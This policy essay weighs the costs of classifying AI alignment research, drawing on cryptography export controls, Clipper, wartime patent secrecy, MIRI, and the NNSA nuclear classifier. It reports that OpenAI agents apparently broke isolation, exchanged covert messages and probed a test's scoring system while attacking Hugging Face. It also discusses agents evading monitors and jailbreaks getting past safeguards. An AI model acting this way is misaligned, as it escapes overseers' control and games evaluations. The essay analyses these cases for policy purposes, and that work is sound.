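The administration had narrowed its controls to the exports that mattered most to the NSA. Companies could sell mass-market products abroad after a single review, which normally took no more than 30 days, but they still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments. Products that protected large communications networks, the main targets of American interception, also stayed under tighter control.

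### The damage in 2015

Many programs continued to support the old export-grade encryption long after the rules changed. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited this support. An attacker who intercepted a connection could ask the website for an export-grade RSA key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The key depended on a number only 512 bits long, which researchers could factor in a few hours for about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's website was among those still offering such keys.

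Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, did the same to the method that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman had found. It tricked the two sides into using a 512-bit modulus, q. Many websites used the same q, so the researchers could spend a week preparing for that q and then break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

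There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack widely. But a policy meant to weaken foreigners' encryption still put Americans at risk 15 years after it ended, because Americans and foreigners used the same software.

### How far alignment research resembles cryptography

| | Cryptography | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival gains from a good method | Messages that others cannot read | AI systems that it can direct and trust |
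| What the other country loses | Access to the rival's secrets | Some military advantage, but usually no access |
| Who suffers if the rival's version is bad | Mainly the rival | The rival and possibly everyone else |
| How officials can set a limit | By key length | No single number measures alignment |
| Who can judge the research | The NSA, then well ahead of outsiders | No agency known to be ahead of the companies |
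| Size of the field | A few dozen researchers in 1982 | Many more, in many countries |

The main reason for restricting encryption, that its use abroad would make it harder for the NSA to read foreign messages, does not apply to most alignment research. If a Chinese laboratory trained its models to report their mistakes honestly, the NSA could still read as many Chinese messages as before. The Chinese armed forces might fight better with those models. That would be a real disadvantage for the United States, but its size varies a great deal from one alignment method to another, whereas the NSA could reasonably treat almost any good cipher in foreign hands as a loss.

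Defences against hijacking are an exception. CAISI found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were much easier to hijack than those on leading American models. An intelligence agency could exploit that weakness to steal data, so a better Chinese defence would keep the agency out much as a good cipher would. An audit that finds hidden objectives might also expose one that an agency had planted. The NSA's old argument therefore applies fairly well to these methods. But Frank Rowlett, one of the NSA's leading cryptologists, had argued since the Second World War that protecting one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. His reply applies here too, because American companies and agencies also run AI agents that outsiders may try to hijack.

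A weak cipher and a badly aligned AI system also differ in whom they can harm. When the Soviet Union used a weak cipher, the NSA could read its messages, and the United States was rarely worse off. A Chinese AI agent that escaped human control could harm Americans too, so a government that withholds an alignment method has to consider a risk that the NSA could mostly ignore when it kept differential cryptanalysis secret.

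The history of cryptography suggests that secrets leak or other people rediscover them, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen in AI. Outside researchers took about three and a half years to rediscover Cocks's method and about 16 to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, at a time when few outsiders worked on either. AI research moves faster and involves far more people. DeepSeek published a way to train reasoning models within months of o1's release, even though OpenAI had kept its own method secret. An obscure method for detecting deception might stay secret longer because fewer people are looking for it.

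The lesson about products applies more directly. Governments can control what a few large companies sell much more easily than what researchers publish, and the Commerce Department's 2026 letter to Anthropic likewise restricted two products. But AI companies prefer to build one model for all their customers. If a company needed a licence to export a safety method, it might leave the method out of every version, as software companies did with strong encryption, and American users would then get the less safe model too.

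An export limit like the 40-bit key would be much harder to write for alignment. Regulators can't set a numerical limit on how honest an exported model may be, and a method that makes an office assistant reliable may also work for a military assistant. Cryptography had part of this problem too, because a system good enough to protect a large bank transfer could also protect a top-secret message.

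Voluntary review had the best record of the government's attempts to control cryptography, but Wallerstein doubted it would suit other fields. It worked when the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, most of the researchers knew one another, and the NSA understood the work well enough to object only rarely. Alignment is a much larger field, and much of the research happens inside companies. A reviewer would also have to judge how a method might help an army, which is harder than recognising a way to break a code.

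## Whether secrecy makes safety research worse

IBM's designers kept their design rules for DES secret and built a strong cipher, but they missed a kind of attack that an outsider later developed. Researchers working in secret on an alignment method could also miss a weakness. The case for classifying a method depends on it continuing to work and improve when only a few people can see it. Evidence from other fields mostly suggests that secrecy slows research and hides mistakes, although some closed programmes have done excellent work. The evidence from AI safety itself is more limited.

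### How secrecy could lower quality

The most obvious cost is that fewer people look for errors. Suppose a method for detecting hidden objectives has a flaw, and each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of noticing it. If n people review the method independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is:

P(missed) = 0.98ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in a piece of safety research, the chance that all of them miss it is about 67 per cent with 20 cleared reviewers and about 2 per cent with 200 reviewers. Colleagues who trained together often overlook the same things, so 20 people on one secret team may catch fewer flaws than 20 strangers would. But many people who read a published paper never check it, so openness may help less than this calculation implies.

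Classification would also make replication rare. Under American rules, researchers cannot see a classified experiment just because they want to repeat it. Normally only citizens can get a clearance, which rules out foreign researchers in American laboratories, and some citizens would rather do work they can publish.

Secret programmes also often divide their work into compartments, so people cleared for one part know nothing about the others. One team might discover that a model has learned to evade its monitor and never learn that another team has already solved the problem on a different model.

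Finally, an organisation has less reason to act on bad news if outsiders can't learn of it. When a company publicly admits a flaw, customers and journalists will ask when the flaw will be fixed. In a secret programme, that pressure may come only from the people who would have to pay for the repair.

### An outsider tests the Clipper system

In 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting police with legal authority listen in. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes how it worked. The chip encrypted messages with an NSA-designed cipher. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which held a copy of the key for that conversation. Police could unlock this copy with a second key that the government kept.

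Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did not need to know how the classified cipher worked. He was testing a prototype card that used the same system, as an unpaid volunteer. According to *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary posted with his permission, the LEAF contained a 32-bit number for the device, the 80-bit encrypted key and a 16-bit checksum, which is a short number calculated from other data that lets the receiver check whether a message is genuine.

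A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a program that generated LEAFs at random would produce one that the other device accepted about once in that many tries. The user could then encrypt messages with the government's strong cipher, and the police would find no usable key in the LEAF. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the flaw about a year after the government announced the chip. AT&T said the Clipper chip, unlike the card, gave users no access to the LEAF, so the attack might not have worked on the chip.

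*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) records the government's reply that its researchers had "recognized and accepted" this weakness because exploiting it would take a user substantial time and trouble. If that is true, secrecy had not prevented the designers from seeing the weakness, but it had hidden it from people deciding whether to adopt the system. If not, the designers had missed a flaw that one volunteer found.

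The closest equivalent to Clipper in alignment research is a safeguard such as a monitor, which also has to work against someone trying to get round it. Its designers may privately accept a weakness that its users would not. But Clipper is a single case, and it is well known because the outsider succeeded. Secret designs that outsiders tested and found sound attract less attention.

### Evidence from two world wars

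*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reports that the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering about 1 in 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015, the office issued one for roughly every 5,000 applications.

Officials chose more important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross relied on timing instead. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited each group, after subtracting the rate for open patents of the same type and year:

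effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open in 1945) − (secret − open in 1940)

Among companies that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Gross found this difference only in citations from other inventors' patents, not in those from the original owner, who had known about the invention all along. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three to four years after the original, and then faded. This suggests that secrecy reduced follow-up work for a few years but did not cause the inventions to be permanently forgotten.

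Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small companies. Secrecy kept products off the market too. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of Du Pont, then America's largest chemical manufacturer. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the company's 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

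Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for companies that did research for the wartime office. These contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share an invention, especially with military suppliers. He also found that secrecy limited the spread of the inventions, since new terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only after the war.

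His study measures how much other people built on an invention, not whether secret inventions had more faults. Citation records also begin only in 1947, so they miss the earliest follow-up work. Still, the results suggest that if a government classified alignment methods, a large AI company with defence contracts might carry on much as the wartime contractors did, while universities and small laboratories would lose the chance to build on its work.

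Scientists who cite the newest work tend to write better papers, but that may only be because productive scientists know and cite one another, as Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger note in their VoxEU summary of *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*. To test whether losing access to the best research affects scientists' work, they studied the First World War and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country.

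After 1914, scientists in the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

War disrupts science in many ways, but both groups lived through it, so comparing them removes part of that problem. The analogy to classification is less exact, because cleared alignment researchers could still read everything others published. Only researchers without clearance would be in the position of the scientists cut off in 1914. The damage would be greatest if the classified methods were the best ones.

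### When closed programmes succeed

In 1970, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the drawbacks of secrecy. Its nine members knew secret research well, and one, Edward Teller, had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The Defense Science Board (1970) concluded that the Pentagon could benefit from cutting the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. It wanted research and most early development to be open, and thought secrecy was most useful for detailed designs and production techniques. It also advised against counting on vital information staying secret for more than a year.

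The board thought secrecy could easily do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". Laboratories that did highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best people, and isolation from other scientists made their work worse. The board also noted that the American lead in computers and microwave electronics had grown after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research.

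These were experienced people's judgments rather than measurements, and the task force said it had been short of time. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years if the trends continued. But American engineers spent much of that decade secretly developing stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar, in one of the great successes of military research. Open science did help them, since part of the theory came from a book that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in 1962.

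The Manhattan Project is an even better example of a closed programme that worked. According to the board, such wartime projects succeeded because most of the best scientists were working full time on secret research, so a project could find many kinds of expertise without consulting outsiders. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, also held regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss one another's problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, would have preferred to keep the groups apart.

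Gross's result for wartime contractors fits the board's explanation. Secrecy seems to do less harm when enough of the relevant people have access to the secret work. A classified alignment programme could meet this condition only by clearing a large share of the AI companies' researchers, because the government's own testing centre is far too small.

Closed programmes may also look better than they are. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secrecy often pays off at first and then slowly damages the institution that relies on it. Officials can later reveal the early successes, which win public support, while keeping the current failures secret. The post offers no data, but its argument is a good reason not to judge secret research by its famous successes.

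### MIRI's closed rooms

A small group may speak more frankly if its members know that what they say will stay private. The Defense Science Board thought secrecy let people in diplomatic negotiations consider a wider range of proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar argument about alignment.

In November 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that its researchers had been shying away from ideas that might also help people build more capable AI. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, the researchers reported thinking more freely and getting further in their brainstorming.

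MIRI also thought its ideas were too unfinished to be much use to anyone else. It compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations that other scientists could use. MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, because it would get less outside feedback and find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, but it still expected to make faster progress on balance.

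The reports of freer thinking are believable, but they came from people who supported the policy, and MIRI did not compare what its researchers produced in open and closed settings. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought a new basis for building AI that people could align, without the usual machine learning methods. Soares did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong.

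Soares did not blame secrecy for the failure, and nobody else can show that it was the cause. The project was very ambitious and might have failed just as completely in public. But because the work is secret, outsiders cannot examine it to decide which of his three explanations is right, so another group could spend years repeating the same mistake.

The useful part of MIRI's secrecy policy was MIRI's freedom to publish whenever it chose, and a government could not easily copy that. In 2020 MIRI published some of its theoretical work, including a new framework for describing agents. Researchers in a classified programme could not decide for themselves when to publish their work.

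### The report that NIST did not publish

Secrecy can also stop people from hearing about problems researchers have already found. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days looking for weaknesses in several AI systems. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. They also found that some categories in NIST's own guide to AI risks were too vague to use.

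The researchers finished a report, but NIST never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. NIST declined to comment. *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on one participant's personal website, confirms that the report never came out, adds that this was in January 2025, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

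Some of the work reached the public anyway. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the exercise's design and findings, but names its host only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST also published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report on a separate pilot in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues evaluated seven applications from five organisations.

Nobody has shown that a developer left a flaw unfixed because NIST withheld the first report. Company representatives attended the exercise, so their companies could start fixing flaws immediately. Developers who were not there did not have that chance, and readers of NIST's guide did not learn which parts of it had failed in practice.

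Nobody had to classify the report or justify withholding it, and the same was true of CAISI's halted publications in 2026. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned".

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how outsiders can help when a developer's own controls fail. The AI platform disclosed the attack on 16 July, a few days after it happened. OpenAI did not discover until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. It then moved to contain them.

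On 26 August, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents behind the attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

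Other developers can use those findings to check whether their own agents have a way to communicate, and to look for agents that investigate the scoring system as well as agents that copy answers. If OpenAI alone had known what happened, every other company would have had to discover the problem for itself.

Hugging Face could speak first because it was a separate company with no duty to keep the test secret. If agents in a classified programme had attacked another classified system, everyone who knew about it might have had to keep it secret. OpenAI published its own report, so the case does not show that it would have hidden the attack. Nor does the case show that a company must publish everything, since outside investigators can be useful even when the public never sees all the evidence. METR could hardly have reconstructed the agents' behaviour without records from inside OpenAI.

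### Which safety work suffers most

Secrecy probably does the most harm to work on detecting and preventing bad behaviour, such as monitors, audits for hidden objectives and defences against jailbreaks. A defence works only if nobody can find a way round it, and the team that built it is badly placed to judge that. Failures are also hard to notice, because a monitor that misses deception gives the same reading as one with nothing to find. Its owner may therefore trust it for years. The Defense Science Board considered it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses, particularly until they were fixed, but warned that the restrictions must not lead people to overlook or neglect those weaknesses.

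Secrecy about evaluation methods and accidents is nearly as harmful. If testers hide how they choose tasks and score answers, in addition to hiding the questions, they may keep using a vague category or a faulty scorer for years.

Theoretical work can probably tolerate a period of secrecy, because unfinished ideas gain less from a wide audience. MIRI's reasons for wanting privacy are strongest for this kind of work. But a theory that nobody can yet test by experiment depends heavily on criticism, so a few months of privacy would do much less harm than ten years of classification.

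Secrecy should do the least harm to research on training methods that make models more useful. If RLHF makes a model worse at answering questions, its users will notice and complain, even if they don't know how the developer trained it. OpenAI kept the training method for o1 secret and still produced a strong reasoning model. Secrecy could hide a method's safety faults, such as teaching a model to please its raters by misleading them, but it would not stop the developer from improving performance.

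The research that survives secrecy best is therefore also the research with the most obvious military value, so two of the four premises behind classification tend to hold for the same methods. The premise that a rival lacks the method is weaker, since DeepSeek soon developed its own alternative to the one behind o1. By contrast, most audits and monitors add little to a model's capability, so a government would gain less by hiding them, and it would lose many of the people who might tell it that an audit or monitor does not work.

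Classification would not end public research on safety, because outside researchers could still study models that anyone can download. The British AI Security Institute found that the best of these trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*. Classification could therefore leave outside researchers with less advanced models and without access to the newest failures or the best attempts at fixing them.

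## Withholding parts of the research instead of all of it

Secrecy harms safety research mainly by keeping out people who could check the work or use it. A government or company can avoid some of that harm by withholding only the part that would help a rival, or by withholding it for less time or from fewer people. This works if somebody can separate the dangerous part from the useful part, which is easier for a test of hacking skills than for a training method.

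### Between publishing and classifying

Developers sometimes publish a method but not the material that others would need to exploit it. In July 2026, Anthropic described how it had tested Claude Opus 5 for skills relevant to biological weapons. In one test, it gave the model RNA sequences with scores from an experiment, without stating the experiment's purpose, and asked it to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Readers can criticise the test because Anthropic published the time limit, token budget and scoring method, but they can't train a model on it without the sequences and an account of what the scores measured, which Anthropic withheld.

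Training methods are harder to split this way because the same details often make a model both safer and more useful, as with InstructGPT.

Another option is to publish everything later. How much lead this gives depends on how soon a rival would find the method anyway. Suppose a rival that lacks the method has a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month. The expected lead from n months of secrecy is then:

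lead = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

If a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a withheld method, delaying publication by one year gives an expected lead of 7.2 months. A delay of ten years, the default length of American classification, gives 10 months, so the last nine years of secrecy add less than three months. If the monthly chance is only 1 per cent, the expected lead is 11 months for a one-year delay and 70 months for a ten-year delay. Long secrecy therefore makes sense only for methods that few people are looking for.

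Delaying publication is particularly useful for flaws that a developer has not yet fixed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a flaw that government testers found in early versions of the company's filters, which could let through text that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed the flaw before publishing the description, which other developers could use to check their own filters.

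Researchers can also share work only with people they have vetted. Guest and colleagues suggest considering this for dual-use findings, which could go only to people building safeguards for powerful AI. They add that this will often be the wrong choice, because fewer people could check the findings or build on them.

Companies already vet some users of their models. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the organisations. American intelligence agencies also used a Mythos model through the project and found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, according to an unnamed official in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified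 US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic also exempts some users from the filters that restrict its models' output.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes restricting access to individual answers from an AI model. A classifier would sort each answer into a risk category, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for it. Most answers would need none. For advanced biology, chemical synthesis or hacking, an institution would have to confirm that the user belonged to it. Splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones would also work less well, because each answer would still fall into a restricted category. Wybitul has not built the system, and leaves open how to choose the categories, protect users' privacy and limit false alarms. A laboratory could sort its unpublished research in a similar way, but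 an employer's confirmation would not show what a person intends to do with the research.

Testing institutes in allied countries can exchange unpublished findings. If one institute finds a way around a monitor, another can repeat the experiment, which partly makes up for the loss of public replication. CAISI and AISI both tested Anthropic's filters. But such exchanges depend on relations between governments, and the White House has already tried to delay AISI's access to new models.

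Finally, a laboratory can employ reviewers with security clearances, who may see both its research and the relevant government secrets. According to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them*, OpenAI says of its Pentagon agreement that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop". That agreement concerns the use of models, but cleared staff could also read a draft paper and ask researchers to remove one paragraph. They might be unable to explain why, so the researchers would have to trust them.

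### How the nuclear classifier works

To judge whether a model reveals dangerous information about nuclear weapons, a tester has to know which information is dangerous, and much of that is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has this knowledge, but AI companies generally do not.

In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get sensitive nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level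 that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company used the list to build and test a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Testing was awkward because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's classifications against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

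The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2 per cent of the time. Since all its errors were missed weapons prompts, these figures show how many of the test prompts were about weapons:

share about weapons = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) = 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. Even at a much lower rate, most flagged conversations could be harmless, because very few real users are trying to build a bomb. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

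The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not give an error rate for real use.

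The NNSA's knowledge of weapons and its detailed findings about Claude stayed secret. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations and that the agency gave it only "high-level metrics and guidance". The public got an account of the procedure and the accuracy figures, and Anthropic offered to help other developers build similar filters.

Secret knowledge could produce a widely usable safeguard here because a filter only has to detect suspicious questions, not contain the answers. Someone who studied the filter closely might learn which subjects worry the NNSA, but would still be far from having a weapon design.

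Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater" in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model might work out something dangerous from public sources, as Howard Morland did for his magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The NNSA's results could help settle the disagreement, but outsiders cannot see them.

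Most alignment methods would be harder to handle this way. The classifier was a fairly ordinary text filter that relied on secret knowledge about bombs. If the secret had been a new training method, the NNSA could not have given companies the benefit without giving them the method. A state could more easily use this approach for filters and tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking.

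The partnership also depended on politics. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology put it in doubt, in a dispute that had nothing to do with whether the classifier worked. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology.

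### A guide for deciding item by item

An agency that wants to keep only parts of a subject secret can write a classification guide, which lists each secret item with its level of secrecy, the reason for it and how long it lasts. People who later write about the subject follow the guide instead of deciding each time what to classify. For example, an entry might classify the code of a simulated network as Secret because a foreign developer could train a hacking agent on it, and declassify the code when testers retire the network.

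The guide below is an illustration, not a government document, and its judgments are rough. It assumes that an American defence agency paid for all six pieces of work, because officials generally cannot classify research that a company did alone. The middle columns apply the four premises of the case for secrecy.

| Item | Raises usable capability? | Does the rival lack it? | Does withholding hurt the rival more? | Does the work survive secrecy? | Decision |
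|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method that makes agents more reliable | Yes | Probably for some months | Only if companies at home can use it | Mostly, since users notice failures | Classify for up to a year and clear companies to use it |
| Interpretability finding about how models recognise tests | Little | Perhaps, but it can study open models | No, since both sides need to detect hidden behaviour | Poorly | Publish |
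| Test environment for hacking agents, with automatic scoring | Yes, if developers train on it | Yes | Yes | Fairly well, if several teams check it | Classify the code and publish the design |
| Test score, such as 3 successes out of 10 | No | Until it can test the model itself | Rarely, since defenders need the warning | Poorly, since outsiders cannot question it | Publish when the model comes out |
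| Unpatched weakness, such as a new jailbreak | Yes, for an attacker | Until somebody else finds it | Yes, until developers fix it | Only briefly, since developers may put off the repair | Tell affected developers at once and publish after the repair |
| Monitoring result, such as agents evading a monitor | Little | Often | No, since an accident could harm both sides | Poorly | Publish without users' data or details of live systems |

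Only the test environment meets all four premises for long. Even so, publishing its design would let outsiders check it for faults. The jailbreak meets them until developers can fix it, but nobody can fix every copy of a model whose weights are public. The developer of such a model would have to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of instructing attackers.

The training method is the hardest case because its military value is high but it may not stay secret. An official might keep it secret for longer if they expected a war, but would not keep it secret at all if they thought the rival was about to publish the same method.

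### Why narrow secrecy may not stay narrow

Narrow restrictions often end up covering more than officials intended. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals but led Anthropic to shut out all its customers. A classification guide could have a similar effect. A researcher who isn't sure whether a paper on monitors reveals too much about a secret test may decide not to write it. Officials also have a reason to err toward secrecy, because a harmful disclosure is more likely to end their careers than an unnecessary secret.

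Precise entries and automatic end dates would limit this, especially if the agency published as much of the guide as it safely could, because people cannot object to entries they have never seen. Security experts could object to the June order because they knew about it, and the government lifted it within weeks.

A second worry is that individually harmless findings can be damaging in combination. One paper might give a model's score on a hacking test, another the steps where it failed, and a third the tools that helped it most. A rival who read all three might learn how to build a better hacking agent. American rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging.

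Taken too far, though, this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might be harmful when combined with others. An official who relies on it should have to specify which findings are dangerous together and what harm they could cause. If those findings are already public, classifying the collection may achieve little, particularly now that AI models can search and combine thousands of papers.

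The people who decide what to keep secret may benefit from the secrecy. The White House runs the framework for testing frontier models and keeps it confidential. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which asked for the framework's release, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Companies have a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic published its classifier's strong test scores, but not how often it was wrong in real use.

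Somebody with different interests has to be able to see the secret and challenge the decision, because no wording in a guide can solve this problem.

### Dividing the power over secrecy

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that people worried about government control of AI should stop hoping to prevent it and try to shape it. He expects states to take control because advanced AI threatens their monopoly on force. Companies can offer only partial reassurance, for example that stealing a model's abilities would take time or that few jailbreaks will work. He thinks intelligence officials will not accept this, and developers will give way even without a law, partly because they share the officials' fears.

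He also thinks the control could last. Governments failed to contain cryptography because anyone could copy it, but frontier AI depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and investors' money. A government that controlled those could use its own AI to watch for competitors and stay ahead of them. Leicht fears this would put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees.

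He accepts that the security risks are real but proposes dividing the power to deal with them. Civilian agencies would share it with intelligence agencies, the legislature with the executive, and outside organisations with the government. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism".

Leicht's prediction is more convincing for models than for alignment methods. A paper can describe a monitor or a training technique, so these methods are more like the cryptography that governments failed to contain. The record on models is also mixed, since the Commerce Department lifted its June order and later removed model weights from its control list. But Leicht allows for reversals and argues that some control usually remains after each one, and the department has kept its power to send private letters.

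His proposal to divide the power does not depend on the prediction, and it would suit a classification guide. NIST and the defence agencies could write the entries together, and Congress could receive the full guide and a yearly count of decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, divides the work in a similar way. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security and health agencies would jointly publish a scale of AI hazards, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

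Sharing the decision would slow it down, which is a problem when a jailbreak is spreading, so an agency could be allowed to withhold an item on its own for 30 days. The secrecy would then end unless the other bodies agreed to extend it. Outside reviewers would also need clearances from the government whose decisions they were checking, so Congress would have to protect them from losing those clearances over an unwelcome finding.
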